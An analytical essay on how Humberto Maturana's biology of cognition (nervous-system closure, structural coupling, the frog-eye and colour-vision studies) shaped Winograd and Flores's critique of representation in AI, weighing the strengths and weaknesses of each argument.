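# Maturana's Biology of Cognition in Winograd and Flores's Critique of Representation

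## The assumption under attack and how Maturana's biology entered the book

*Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, is about the design of computers, though little of its first half discusses them. Winograd was an American researcher in artificial intelligence (AI), and Flores was a Chilean engineer who had served as a government minister. They had come to think that AI rested on a mistaken account of how people think, and they wanted to replace that account before proposing new machines. They drew much of the replacement from philosophy, above all from Martin Heidegger, and some from the biology of Humberto Maturana. Maturana was a Chilean neurophysiologist who studied vision in frogs and pigeons and came to deny that animals get around by building a model of the world inside their heads.

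### The representation hypothesis

Most people working on AI in the 1970s and early 1980s thought the view Maturana denied was too obvious to need stating. On this view, a robot that has to fetch a cup needs an internal state that stands for the cup and its position, and the robot will succeed or fail depending on whether that position is right. A representation is an internal state like this one, which stands for something outside the system and can be right or wrong about it. The representation hypothesis is the stronger assumption that thought is the manipulation of internal symbols that refer to objects and properties in the world.

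Winograd and Flores thought the assumption that the mind works with representations of the outside world was older than AI. According to Himanka's *Ohjelmoinnin fenomenologisista lähtökohdista*, a Finnish study of the book, their second chapter introduces this hypothesis as the common basis of all theories of mind in what they call the rationalistic tradition, which treats the methods of logic and natural science as the pattern for all intelligent thought. The University of Warwick's reading notes, *Winograd and Flores Chapter 6*, quote the book's wording for the AI version, in which the manipulation of symbolic representations "can be understood as referring to the world". The phrase leaves open whether the machine or an observer does the understanding, and much of Maturana's argument depends on that question.

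Leading figures in the field held the hypothesis openly. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, described the mind in terms of symbol structures and the operators that transform them. Computers built from quite different physical devices can realize the same symbol structures, and Simon thought a theory of mental representation could likewise be compatible with many biological realizations. He called this fortunate, since very little was known about the biological foundations of human memory. John McCarthy, another founder, had proposed in 1958 to express a robot's information about the world in sentences of mathematical logic. Some would state general facts, especially about the effects of actions, and others would report what the robot's sense organs had picked up about its current situation. When McCarthy (1986) restated the programme in reply to Winograd and other critics, he granted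 that some of the phenomena they had pointed to were real problems for AI systems to solve, and he kept the programme but modified it.

### SHRDLU

Winograd had himself written one of the hypothesis's showpieces. Between 1968 and 1970, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he built SHRDLU, a program that conversed in typed English about a tabletop of coloured blocks, pyramids and boxes. Winograd (1973) observed in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* that most earlier attempts to model language understanding had dealt with a single component of language, such as its grammar or the connections between its meanings. SHRDLU combined these components. One part of the program parsed the sentence, using a grammar that Winograd had taken from the linguist Michael Halliday, his teacher in London. Another part worked out what the words meant, using a dictionary and the context.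 A problem-solving part then drew inferences from a stored description of each object's type, colour and position, and updated the description whenever the program simulated moving something.

The demonstration dialogue on Stanford University's *SHRDLU* page shows what the program could do. It picks up a big red block on command, but when told to grasp the pyramid, it replies that it does not understand which pyramid the person means, since the scene contains more than one. The next request is harder: find a block taller than the one you are holding and put it into the box. To comply, the program has to look up which block the simulated hand holds, compare heights across the stored description, and decide whether "it" means the block in the hand or the taller one. The program prints its guess about the meaning of "it" before acting. When asked, SHRDLU could also explain why it had made a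 particular move.

In 1970 this was astonishing. Vendelø, in *An Interview with Terry A. Winograd* (2002), still writes that SHRDLU "really understands" its world and has complete knowledge of the blocks it represents internally. There was no real table, and Winograd told Vendelø that no real robot arm was ever connected to the program. The knowledge was complete because the stored description was the only blocks world there was. A representation should be capable of being wrong, but SHRDLU's description had nothing outside it to be wrong about, and the programmer had decided beforehand which objects and properties existed. The program therefore showed that manipulating symbols can be enough for sensible talk about a small world made of the same symbols. It gave no evidence about whether people and frogs deal with their surroundings in this way.

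Winograd came to reject the idea that thinking about a dog activates "some kind of computer-like symbol for the concept of dog". He did not doubt that thinking has a physical explanation. In a February 2000 interview, he said that he regarded it as a purely mechanical process and did not believe that anything went on in his mind that the motion of molecules in his brain could not explain. A person could agree with him about symbols and still hold that the brain represents dogs in some other way. Maturana went further, holding that representation of any kind is the wrong notion for explaining how a nervous system works.

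### From Santiago to Stanford

Maturana's biology reached the book through Chilean politics. Maturana had returned to Santiago in 1960, after six years of study and research in England and the United States, to teach and do research at the University of Chile's medical school. In *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (Maturana and Varela, 1980), he recalls that two questions occupied him there and seemed to lead in opposite directions: what makes a living thing living, and what happens in perception. In 1968 he went to the laboratory of the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster at the University of Illinois. Von Foerster got him invited to speak the following March at a Chicago symposium on the anthropology of cognition. The organizers wanted a survey of the neurophysiology, but Maturana decided to leave out nerve impulses and synapses and ask what cognition is for a living thing. While preparing the talk,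 he concluded that his two questions had the same answer. The talk grew into the essay "Biology of Cognition".

His co-author was Francisco Varela, a former student who had gone to Harvard for a doctorate in biology. Varela returned to Chile on 2 September 1970, two days before Salvador Allende, a socialist, won the presidential election. The two men set out to state Maturana's ideas about living systems more exactly, and published the result in Santiago in 1972 as *De máquinas y seres vivos* ("On machines and living beings"). The book popularized Maturana's term autopoiesis, which describes the organization of a system, such as a living cell, whose processes continually produce the components and boundary that make it up.

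Flores was by then working for Allende's government. In July 1971, aged twenty-eight and third in rank at the agency that was nationalizing Chilean industry, he wrote to the British management consultant Stafford Beer for advice. Beer was an expert in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Medina (2012) recounts in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* how the letter led to Project Cybersyn, an attempt to manage the nationalized economy in close to real time with one mainframe computer, a network of telex machines and a futuristic operations room. Beer based the scheme on a model of organizations derived from the human nervous system.

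The biologists and the planners knew one another. In a recollection quoted by Sáez Rubilar in *El problema de la autopoiesis y los sistemas históricos*, Varela says that Beer was so enthusiastic about the manuscript on autopoiesis that its authors asked him for a preface, and that Flores and others on the project listened attentively to the biologists' ideas. Maturana and von Foerster also taught cybernetics to the project's engineers and administrators, although Letelier (2022) notes in *Cybernetics in Chile* that neither was directly involved in running the project day to day.

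None of this makes Cybersyn an application of Maturana's biology. The project seems closer to the opposite view, that an internal model guides action, applied here to a whole country. Software was to pick out anomalies in the economic data and predict what would happen next, the plans included an economic simulator, and officials would press buttons to call up slides of figures and photographs from the factories. The Chilean episode does show that Flores knew of Maturana's ideas, and took an interest in them, years before he met Winograd.

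The army overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973 and ended the project. Flores spent three years in prison. Once conditions had eased, friends could smuggle books in to him, and according to Himanka he read Heidegger and Maturana. Himanka dates Flores's shift from cybernetics to phenomenology (the philosophical study of experience as people live it) to his imprisonment and the eighteen months that followed. The San Francisco chapter of Amnesty International took up his case, but the Chilean government would release him only if he had a job waiting abroad. Two Stanford professors, Bob Floyd and George Dantzig, found the money for a research associate post in the computer science department.

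Winograd had never heard of Fernando Flores, though both were in Stanford's computer science department. When Winograd met Varela at a meeting, Varela asked how Flores was getting on at Stanford and insisted, over Winograd's protests, that he was in computer science. Winograd looked him up, and the two began to talk. Flores gave him a book on the philosophy of science, and they decided to write a paper about it, which, as Winograd told Vendelø, "turned into a monograph that turned into a book". Flores soon left for a doctorate at Berkeley. Winograd sat on his committee there, but remembered Flores as clearly the one leading their work.

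An early result of the change in Winograd's outlook was *What Does it Mean to Understand Language?* (1980), published in *Cognitive Science* well before the book. A couple of years later Ringle, in *What Can Philosophy Contribute to the Study of Natural Language Processing?*, cited it as a case of an AI researcher acknowledging that philosophy had helped his work. Ringle mentions philosophy, not biology, so his remark helps date the change in Winograd's thinking but does not settle how much of it was due to Maturana. The personal connection did last, and the journal *Cybernetic* (1985) listed Maturana, von Foerster and Winograd together on its editorial board.

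### A biologist beside Heidegger

The fourth of the book's twelve chapters, "Cognition as a biological phenomenon", is largely devoted to Maturana. It is in the theoretical first part, between a chapter on Heidegger's account of understanding and one on language. The part on computers begins with chapter 7, "Computers and representation", so its discussion of machines can build on the earlier case against representation in living things.

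The main texts behind chapter 4 are "Biology of Cognition", which the 1980 volume reprints together with an English version of the essay on autopoiesis, and a later paper, Maturana (1978), in *Biology of Language*. The later paper aims to give a scientific description of the observer, meaning someone who can describe things in language. The chapter's title echoes a sentence near the start of "Biology of Cognition", where Maturana declares that cognition "is a biological phenomenon and can only be understood as such". This flatly contradicts Simon, for whom a psychologist may leave the biology for later because symbols are what matters and many kinds of material can carry them. If Maturana is right, a theory of thought that leaves out biology cannot explain thought.

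Winograd and Flores pair Maturana with Heidegger, who had no interest in neurons, because they took the two to have reached much the same conclusion. They credit Heidegger with rejecting the split between an inner subject and an outer object. In his account, people are first of all engaged in a world, and they perceive separate things only when they step back from what they are doing. Maturana started from the nervous system, which he treated as closed, and held that objects and properties exist only in the distinctions an observer draws and have no part in the biological mechanism. The pairing gave the attack on representation support from laboratory science as well as philosophy, which must have mattered to the engineers among their readers.

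Maturana's biology also gave the book's critics a second target. Heidegger's description of everyday life might be accurate even if Maturana was wrong about the nervous system, and the biology might be sound even if it had no bearing on computers. The biological argument therefore has to be judged separately. Its thesis is that organisms act successfully in their surroundings without building internal models of them, so AI is mistaken if it equates thinking with manipulating representations.

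## Why Maturana called the nervous system closed

Maturana's case against internal models depends on his claim that the nervous system is closed. He meant that every state of neural activity arises from other neural activity and leads to more of it, so the network's own operation has no inputs or outputs. This sounds plainly false for an animal with eyes and ears. Maturana reached the claim through a theory of what living things are and through experiments on vision, and he stated it mostly in the theory's terms.

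### Systems that make themselves

Maturana separated a system's organization from its structure. Organization is the set of relations that makes a system the kind of thing it is, while structure is the actual components and relations that realize it at a given time. A car factory can replace every robot on its assembly line and remain a car factory, because only its structure has changed. If the owners sell the line and turn the building into flats, the organization is lost and the factory no longer exists. In the introduction to Maturana and Varela, Maturana gives the general rule that a system keeps its identity as long as its structural changes stay within the limits of its organization.

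Maturana (1970), in *Biology of Cognition*, described the organization of living cells as circular. A cell uses the energy released by its metabolism to build proteins, nucleic acids and other large molecules out of small ones. Some of those proteins are the enzymes that keep the metabolism going. The cell also builds the membrane that holds it together. Maturana later named this self-producing organization autopoiesis. A car factory, by contrast, produces cars and has to get its robots and walls from outside. Whitaker (2003), in *Encyclopaedia Autopoietica*, calls such a system allopoietic and notes that an observer sets its boundaries by deciding what counts as its input and output.

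Mingers (1991) points out in *The Cognitive Theories of Maturana and Varela* that the nervous system is not itself autopoietic. Neural activity produces more neural activity, but the body as a whole makes the neurons. So the claim that the nervous system is closed needs its own support, since a reader could accept everything Maturana says about cells and still reject it.

Some of that support comes from the idea of a structure-determined system, one whose structure determines what can affect it and how it will change. The same push of a finger can send a lift to the fourth floor or silence an alarm clock, because the two are built differently. Maturana called such an outside event a perturbation, meaning that it triggers a change in the system without specifying what the change will be. Light can perturb an animal only if the animal has light-sensitive cells. Maturana thought that every system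 science can study is structure-determined, which would include computers.

### The frog's eye

Physiologists had long assumed that the eye sends the brain a kind of copy of the light falling on it, and they had usually tested the retina with small spots of light. Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959), in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, suspected that such spots were misleading, so they showed frogs the sort of things a frog would eat or flee. Frogs suited this purpose because their eyes do not follow prey as human eyes do, their retinas are much the same all over, and they notice stationary things so little that they will starve to death surrounded by food that does not move.

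The team laid each leopard frog (*Rana pipiens*) on a cork platform under a moist cloth to keep it still, and put a fine electrode into either the optic nerve or the tectum, the part of the brain where the nerve's fibres end. They placed a grey aluminium hemisphere, fourteen inches across, around the eye. They could move small objects inside the hemisphere by dragging a magnet over the outside, and record which fibres fired.

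There were four main classes of fibre, all nearly indifferent to the general level of light. Contrast detectors fire when a sharp edge enters a small patch of the visual field, about two degrees wide, and go on firing if it stops there. Moving-edge detectors, with patches of about twelve degrees, fire only while the edge moves. Dimming detectors respond to darkening over about fifteen degrees. (A few further fibres measured how dark it was over a wide area.)

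The experimenters found the convexity detectors the most remarkable. These fibres respond to small dark objects with a curved or pointed boundary. When the team moved an eight-degree square through a seven-degree patch, the fibre did not respond if an edge led, but responded well if a corner did. It stayed silent when they waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the frog. It fired vigorously when they moved a fly-sized object over the photograph, but not at all when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together. They were tempted to call the detectors "bug perceivers".

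The anatomy was also evidence against the idea that the eye sends the brain a copy of the image. About a million light receptors feed half a million ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve, and each ganglion cell receives signals from many thousands of receptors. The paper concludes that signals reach the brain in a "language already highly organized and interpreted".

This is good evidence against the idea that the eye sends the brain a copy of the image, but it is not yet evidence against representation. The four classes of fibre end in four layers of the tectum. Each layer contains a continuous map of the retina, and the four maps are exactly aligned, one above another. When the team cut the optic nerve in a few frogs and waited about three months, the fibres grew back to the right regions and layers. These maps are very strong candidates for an internal state that stands for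 a fly in a certain place. Maturana had seen it this way himself. He says in the introduction to Maturana and Varela that in the frog papers he and his colleagues assumed that there was an objective reality outside the animal, and that the animal gathered information about it and then computed suitable behaviour. He began to doubt this only when he studied colour vision.

### Colour and wavelength

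Mingers describes the 1968 colour study by Maturana, Gabriela Uribe and Samy Frenk as one of pigeons, but its title refers to the primate retina. Maturana's recollections explain most of the discrepancy. He and Frenk began working with pigeons in 1961, at first studying how they see form. Maturana Romesín (1963), in *Directional movement and horizontal edge detectors in the pigeon retina*, reported some ganglion cells that respond only to edges moving in a particular direction and others that respond to horizontal edges moving up or down, and he traced this selectivity to the sensitivity of each neuron. Uribe then joined them, and the colour work began in 1964. The recordings probably came from pigeons, but the 1968 theory had to account for colour as people experience it, and pigeons cannot report what they see.

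The recordings showed familiar types of cell that responded in opposite ways to different parts of the spectrum. But the three researchers had trouble matching the activity of these cells to the colours in front of the eye. Quite different mixtures of light, in simple or complicated shapes, can give a person the same experience of colour. The shape of the object also affected how the cells responded, although their receptive fields (the patches of retina to which they were sensitive) were unrelated to that shape.

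Coloured shadows show, without electrodes, that the colour people see does not always match the wavelengths of the light. Two lamps, one white and one with a red filter, light the same white wall, which looks pink. A hand held in front of the lamps casts two shadows. The shadow where the hand blocks the white lamp receives only red light and looks red. The shadow where it blocks the red lamp receives only white light, so one would expect it to look white or grey, yet people see it as bluish green. An instrument would find no more green there than in any other white light. Mingers refers to *The Tree of Knowledge*, a later introduction by Maturana and Varela, for a practical illustration that the same wavelength can lead to different experiences of colour. In a passage that The Marginalian (2026) quotes, Maturana and Varela conclude that an experience of colour corresponds to a "specific pattern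 of states of activity in the nervous system", and that the structure of the nervous system determines this pattern.

Maturana, Uribe and Frenk therefore stopped trying to match retinal activity to the light and tried to match it to the colour a person reports. This meant describing the activity of the ganglion cells without reference to the stimulus, and treating the report as if it represented the state of the whole nervous system. Maturana says this approach let them generate the observer's whole range of colours. He considered the result very fundamental and complained that it had appeared in "a very unknown article". Mingers describes a direct correlation between retinal activity and experience, which seems too strong, since the reports appear to have come from people and the recordings from animals.

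Later work on primates complicates the match further. According to an abstract reproduced by Neuroscience News, the most common colour-sensitive ganglion cells combine the receptors' signals in a way that fits people's thresholds for detecting colours but not how the colours look to them. The study concerns differently tuned ganglion cells in the centre of the retina, so how colours look may still have a basis in those cells.

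A more awkward possibility for Maturana is that colour does follow something outside the observer. Land (1977), in *The Retinex Theory of Color Vision*, proposed that perceived colour is independent of the flux of light energy but correlates with the reflectance of objects, the proportion of light at each wavelength that a surface sends back. A tomato looks red at noon and by lamplight because its surface stays the same even when the light coming from it changes. On a view like Land's, the green shadow is an error in a process that usually gets surfaces right. The visual system corrects for the pinkish light on the wall, and wrongly applies the same correction to the one patch that the red lamp does not reach. The colour work would then show that the nervous system does not map wavelengths, but it could still map surfaces. Maturana could answer that reflectance, too, is something an observer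 measures. But that answer already assumes his account of the observer and the closed network, so he cannot also use it as evidence for closure.

### The steps to closure

Maturana drew a much larger conclusion from the colour work, that one has to treat the nervous system as closed to explain how it operates. Mingers explains the reasoning by starting with the simplest case, an amoeba. A chemical in the water changes the elasticity of the amoeba's membrane, its contents flow in that direction, and it surrounds a piece of food. The membrane both senses and moves. Neurons separate these two functions, and in many animals the sensory and motor neurons are linked by interneurons, which connect only to other neurons. In humans, interneurons outnumber sensory and motor neurons 100,000 to one. Nearly every neuron in the human brain therefore responds to and acts on other neurons, though blood chemistry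 also affects them.

At the edges of the network, light enters the eye and nerves act on muscles. Maturana argued that activity going out through the muscles comes back in through the senses. When someone touches a hot plate, sensory neurons fire, motor neurons contract a muscle, the hand comes away, and the sensory neurons quieten down. Activity in one part of the network has changed activity in another, by way of the hand and the plate. Lettvin and colleagues also found a shorter route in the frog, through fibres running from the tectum back to the retina. They thought that these fibres altered the sensitivity of the ganglion cells, so even the first signals from the eye would depend partly on what the brain was doing.

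The longer loop does pass through the outside world, which Maturana compared to a synapse, the tiny gap between two neurons that chemicals cross to pass the signal on. Nobody says that the nervous system is open at each of its synapses. Maturana imagined an observer standing in one of these gaps, who would see an output on one side and an input on the other, and would describe an open network instead of a nervous system. In his view, people who treat the eyes as inputs and the muscles as outputs make the same mistake because they happen to be standing in a larger gap.

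If the network is closed in this way, perception and hallucination are alike within its operation. A fly, a drug or an electrode might set off the same pattern of activity, and nothing in the pattern would show which of them had caused it. Only somebody who can see that there is no fly can call it a hallucination. Maturana thought that older experiments could have led to the same conclusion, such as those of the early 1940s in which Stone rotated the eyes of salamanders. A salamander with its eye turned upside down lunges the wrong way for its prey. Its brain deals with the activity from the eye just as before, and the onlooker sees that the food is somewhere else.

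This argument is convincing for a single moment but less so over time. A person who turns away from a real fly stops seeing it, and a person who grabs at an imaginary one finds nothing in their hand. Perception and hallucination therefore usually lead to different later activity in the nervous system, which can respond to the difference. A hallucination would remain indistinguishable from perception only if it changed with the person's every movement as a perception would.

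Signals plainly cross the senses, and Maturana never denied it. Mingers puts the distinction well when he says that the sensory and motor surfaces are open to the world in an interactional sense but not in an organizational one. Light and heat act on the sensory cells all the time. Closure concerns the relations that make the nervous system the kind of system it is, and isolation, which would mean that nothing outside could affect it, is no part of the claim. (How a network closed in this sense comes to suit its surroundings is a question about its history with them, which Maturana called structural coupling.)

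Even so, the claim has a weaker and a stronger version. The definition in Maturana's 1978 paper requires that any change of activity in the network lead to other changes of activity in it. Few physiologists would dispute that, and it is compatible with the network's having inputs. Mingers adds that neural activity always results from earlier neural activity, which would exclude inputs but seems to be false of the sensory cells. When the experimenters of 1959 dragged a black disc in front of a frog's eye, the disc caused the change in the retina. The frog was lying still under its cloth and had done nothing to bring the disc there, so the loop through its muscles was not operating. Maturana could reply that the experimenters had opened the network themselves by treating the eye as an input. But flies also appear in front of a frog without the frog's having done anything to bring them there.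 The comparison between a synapse and the gap between muscles and sensory cells therefore fails, because what crosses a synapse depends mainly on the neuron on the far side, whereas the surroundings go on changing whatever the animal does. Closure seems to be more a decision to describe the nervous system from within than an experimental finding, though that description may still be useful.

### Triggers and information

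Outside events still affect a closed nervous system, so Maturana's account depends heavily on the claim that they trigger changes in it without specifying them. He argued for this claim about systems in general. He called an interaction instructive if an outside event could by itself specify the state of whatever it acted on. All systems open to such interactions would end up in the same state whenever the same event acted on them, and no observer could tell them apart. Scientists do tell systems apart by their different responses, so the systems' own structures must determine those responses. He concluded that describing any interaction as a transfer of information is "at best, metaphorical".

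The conclusion goes further than Maturana's argument supports. A mercury thermometer and an electronic one respond to heat differently because their structures differ. Once the structure is fixed, however, the reading depends on the temperature, and anyone who knows the instrument can infer the temperature from the reading. In the mathematical theory of communication, this is enough for the reading to carry information about the temperature, because knowing the reading reduces uncertainty about it. Maturana's argument rules out an event that determines the outcome alone, but not an outcome that varies reliably with the event.

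Nervous activity does vary reliably with outside events, and experimenters can use it to infer what those events were. Neuroscientists can train a computer model on brain scans of people looking at pictures, then use it to work out from a new scan which picture a person was looking at. The frog recordings already allowed a more modest inference. When a single convexity fibre fired, an experimenter who knew its patch of the visual field could infer that something small and dark had probably entered it. These fibres could respond to objects less than three minutes of arc across, about a tenth of the apparent width of the full moon, and their responses changed little when the team dimmed the light about three hundredfold. Such inferences would fail if outside events merely triggered nervous activity.

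Maturana's reply begins with the detector, whose structure determines what it responds to. The convexity fibres hardly responded to objects lighter than their background, so they might not respond to a pale fly on a dark leaf. He would add that information about flies belongs to the description given by an observer who can see both the fly and the fibre's activity. Lettvin and colleagues came close to saying this in 1959, when they compared the optic nerve to a man who watches the clouds and reports them in code to a weather station. Someone who can see the same piece of sky will soon work out the code. Researchers who decode brain scans can do this because they have both the pictures and the scans, but the brain has no separate pictures against which to check its own activity.

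The reply is a fair warning against inferring that an animal can read its own nervous activity because an experimenter can. But it does not show that the experimenter invented the correlation. Frogs' eyes responded to small dark moving things before physiologists noticed, and the frogs' feeding depended on those responses. Maturana had written in 1970 that light modifies a cat's sensors while a visible thing such as a bird modifies the cat, although he attributed both observations to an observer. So nervous activity can carry information about the world in the sense that a thermometer carries information about temperature. The closure of the nervous system does not settle whether the frog also needs an internal state that stands for the fly and could be wrong about it, because that depends on how the frog catches flies.

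## Structural coupling and the argument against internal models

A frog catches flies because its eyes, brain and tongue suit a world with flies in it. If its nervous system is closed, this fit needs explaining. Maturana called it structural coupling. He said it arises between a changeable system and its surroundings, or another system, through a history of interactions that the changeable system has survived. He thought such a history could explain everything that other biologists explained with an internal model.

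### Fit without a blueprint

Structural coupling requires a system that can change its structure without losing its organization, and surroundings that keep perturbing it. Each structural change alters what can perturb the system next, and how. If a change destroys the organization, the coupling ends. Maturana therefore described the surroundings as selecting a path among the changes that the system's own structure makes possible. After a long history in fairly regular surroundings, the surviving systems have structures that suit those surroundings.

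In the evolution of a species, selection works on differences between offspring. A frog whose retina hardly responded to small moving objects would have eaten less and left fewer descendants. Frogs came to have retinas that do respond, though no frog needed a stored description of a fly. Maturana gave bone as an example of selection within a single life. The body first lays down the thin plates inside a bone without regard to the direction of stress, and then keeps dissolving and replacing them. Because it mostly dissolves the plates that are not under stress, those that remain run along the lines of stress. The plates come to suit the load, though the body contains no diagram of it.

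Maturana (1978), in *Cognition*, explained behaviour in the same way. The structure behind an instinct formed over the history of the species, and the structure behind a learned skill formed during the animal's life. Once either structure exists, it operates in the present, and its history explains only how it arose.

In his 1970 essay, Maturana imagined two teams of thirteen builders. One team has a leader with a full set of plans and drawings of the finished house. The other has no leader, and each worker has a copy of the same book, which explains only what to do in each position relative to the other workers. The book doesn't describe a house, but both teams build one. Maturana thought genes and nervous systems work like the second team's book.

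The house-building example describes well how an embryo develops, since no cell holds a plan of the finished animal. It is less convincing as an account of behaviour. The workers need no representation of the house, but each has to register where the neighbours are, and will lay a brick in the wrong place if mistaken. The workers could therefore still have many small internal states that stand for something nearby.

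### The pilot in the fog

At least three times, Maturana told the story of a pilot flying on instruments. In the 1970 version, the pilot cannot see out of the plane and only keeps his instrument readings within certain limits, following either a fixed plan or one that the readings determine. When he steps out, his friends congratulate him on a perfect flight and landing in total darkness, which bewilders him. In the version in *Cognition*, he might answer, "I did not fly, I was only maintaining certain dials within specified readings". The pilot and his dials stand for the closed nervous system, and the friends are the observers. Flying and landing are relations between a plane and the ground, and only the friends can see both.

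The version in *Biology of Language* adds that what happens inside the plane amounts to a flight only if the plane's structure matches the medium around it. In a simulator, the pilot could make the same movements in response to the same readings without leaving the ground. Maturana concluded that successful behaviour is always a match between the structures of organism and medium, and that the organism's internal activity is the same whether or not anyone calls it a landing.

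The story clearly shows that a controller can succeed without knowing what its readings are about. But it was an unfortunate choice for an argument against representation, because an altimeter is a standard example of a device whose states stand for something outside it. It works out height from air pressure. If the plane flies into a region of lower pressure and the pilot does not reset the altimeter, it reads too high, and the plane may hit a hill while every needle is where the pilot is supposed to keep it. Maturana could correctly say that plane and medium no longer match, but the particular mismatch that explains the crash is between the reading and the height. Explaining the pilot's safe landings therefore requires facts from outside the cockpit, even though his hand movements can be explained without them.

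### The argument premise by premise

Maturana did not number the steps of his argument, but the essays of 1970 and 1978 contain all of them:

1. The structure of an organism at each moment determines every change it undergoes, including every change in its nervous system.
2. Outside events can therefore trigger these changes but cannot specify them.
3. The organism's behaviour suits its surroundings because a history of interactions, in its species and in its own life, has selected a structure that fits them.
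4. Only an observer, who sees both the organism and its surroundings, can see that a neural state matches something in the world.
5. "Representation" is a name for this match, so it describes a relation that the observer sees and is no mechanism inside the organism.

Winograd and Flores adopted most of this. O'Malley (1988), reviewing their book for the *Knowledge Engineering Review*, says they follow Maturana in denying that properties of the environment map onto states of the nervous system. Structural changes in the nervous system do correspond to the events that led to them, but the correspondence is historical and does not make the neural structure refer to anything.

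Few scientists would reject the first premise, and the second holds if "specify" means "determine alone". The weakest step is from the fourth premise to the fifth. A locksmith can see that a key fits a lock and the key cannot, but the fit still explains why the door opens. Similarly, a frog cannot compare its neural activity with the fly, but the match between them can still explain why the frog's tongue hits its target.

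People have also drawn different conclusions from the argument. The most radical is that organisms have no representations. A more cautious one is that representations exist only in an observer's description. The mildest is that people, and perhaps other animals, have representations but do not ordinarily use them to act.

Maturana's 1970 essay mostly supports the cautious conclusion. In a section called "Representation", Maturana allows that states of neural activity "can be said to represent" relations arising at the sensory surfaces, though not an independent environment. He adds that such terms express a correspondence seen by the observer. Yet he also writes that a nervous system can interact with representations of its own interactions, and he builds his account of self-consciousness on this ability. By 1978 he was stricter, stating in *Cognition* that the organism and its nervous system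 "do not operate upon representations", however things look to an observer. This position combines the radical conclusion about the mechanism with the cautious one about how people talk.

The mildest conclusion comes from the book's use of Heidegger. In O'Malley's summary, someone driving in a nail relies on familiarity with hammering and needs no explicit representation of the hammer. Representations appear when something goes wrong and the person must stop and think. Winograd and Flores needed to allow for representations in such cases, since people draw plans and discuss them. This mild conclusion is enough for their argument against an approach to AI that equated thinking with manipulating representations. Maturana's stronger conclusions would make their case more sweeping, but they are much harder to defend.

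### Learning, memory and language

If the argument is right, learning cannot be the storing of representations. Maturana drew on an experiment in which Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in darkness except for sessions in a kind of carousel. One kitten walked, and its movements carried a second kitten around in a basket, so the two saw much the same things. The walking kitten learned to guide itself by sight, and the passenger did not. Maturana concluded that what looks like handling an environment visually is a set of correlations between the muscles and the senses. The experiment is strong evidence that the kittens had to move to learn, but it is less clear what they learned, since an animal might also need to move to build a representation of the space around it.

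Maturana explained recognition without assuming that the nervous system stores past scenes. When an animal first meets a certain kind of situation, it responds and also enters an internal state that an observer would call anxiety or uncertainty. The experience changes the nervous system so that this state no longer occurs in situations of that kind, and the animal treats them as known. If the state fails to occur on a first meeting, the result is déjà vu. If the nervous system cannot suppress the state afterwards, everything seems new, as it does to people who have lost their recent memory.

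This ingenious explanation shows that recognizing a thing does not require comparing it with a stored picture. But the suppression has to be selective, because an animal used to one burrow should still be uneasy at another. Something in its nervous system must therefore have changed in a way that depends on which burrow it visited. Recall is even harder to explain. Maturana described it as producing behaviour that meets a recurring demand, or that an observer would class as a repetition, and Winograd and Flores adopted this account. It suits riding a bicycle much better than remembering where one left it, because remembering requires behaviour that depends on a particular place that is out of sight.

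Maturana's account of language begins with two organisms that change each other's structure. For example, a dog fetches its lead, its owner reaches for a coat, and after some months each action reliably triggers the other. Maturana calls the interlocked behaviour that develops between coupled organisms a consensual domain. Barking at the door could have served the same purpose as fetching the lead, and neither action has any meaning outside the pair's shared history. For Maturana, language begins when organisms in such a domain coordinate how they coordinate their behaviour, as people do when they ask what a word means. An utterance orients the listener towards something in the listener's own range of possible interactions, rather than carrying information from the speaker.

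Maturana gave the example "They are flying planes", which he held is unambiguous for the two people talking and ambiguous only to an onlooker who does not share their context. This is surely too simple, since listeners often have to ask what a speaker meant. Winograd and Flores concluded that conversation needs enough coupling to keep misunderstandings infrequent and a commitment on both sides to talk them through when they occur, but does not need an objective standard of meaning.

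O'Malley agreed that language needs a shared background but objected that "at some point and in some way language has to refer to the world". Suppose two flatmates agree that there is milk in the fridge when the fridge is empty. Their conversation goes smoothly, and each is perfectly coupled to the other. Maturana could point out that opening the door will lead to another interaction, but the flatmates were wrong before either of them opened it. An account of how people coordinate their behaviour does not yet explain how a sentence can be false while everyone acts on it harmoniously.

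### History, regulators and maps

Some philosophers think a state is a representation because of its history, which Maturana offered in place of representation. Ruth Millikan developed a view of this kind in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). On such a view, a state represents a fly if the mechanisms that produce and use it survived because states like it helped ancestors catch flies. When a frog snaps at a black disc dragged past by an experimenter, the frog's neural state is wrong, because the disc is not what such states were selected for. Maturana's third premise supplies the kind of history this theory requires.

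Maturana would answer that history does not operate in the present and that error is a judgment made by the observer. In *Cognition*, he describes a teacher who asks a student to measure a tower with an altimeter. The student uses the instrument's length to triangulate the tower's height, and the teacher fails him. Maturana comments that the student was mistaken only by the standard of a teacher who had expected him to use physics rather than geometry. That seems right about the student, but a frog that regularly snaps at discs will starve, whatever anyone expected of it. Maturana also held that an organism is either coupled to its medium or disintegrating, which is hard to reconcile with a frog that misses half its flies and lives. Millikan's approach can account for each miss. But it has trouble determining whether the frog's internal state stands for a fly, food or a small dark thing,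 and biologists may never have evidence that settles this.

A theorem that Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970 seems to contradict Maturana outright. Its title is *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They considered a system whose states *s* occur with fixed probabilities, a regulator that responds to each state with an action *r*, and an outcome *z* that depends on both. The regulator is good to the extent that it makes the outcomes predictable, which means keeping their entropy, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), as low as possible. (A regulator that always produced the same disaster would score perfectly.)

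Suppose the regulator responds to a given state sometimes with an action that leads to one outcome and sometimes with an action that leads to another. It could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always responding to that state with the outcome that is more common overall. The best regulator therefore produces a single outcome for each state. If several actions produce that outcome, it can drop all but one without raising the entropy. The simplest of the best regulators thus has exactly one action for each state, so *r* = *h*(*s*) for some function *h*.

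Conant and Ashby called the regulator a model only in the sense that this function exists. The theorem holds only if the regulator's action can depend on the state of the system, no available regulator would achieve lower entropy, and the regulator has no needless variety. A table pairing situations with responses would qualify, as would a frog that snaps at any small, dark, moving thing. Maturana could accept the theorem as an outside description of structural coupling. But the theorem does not show that the regulator contains anything it could use when the system is absent, which is what most people mean by an internal model.

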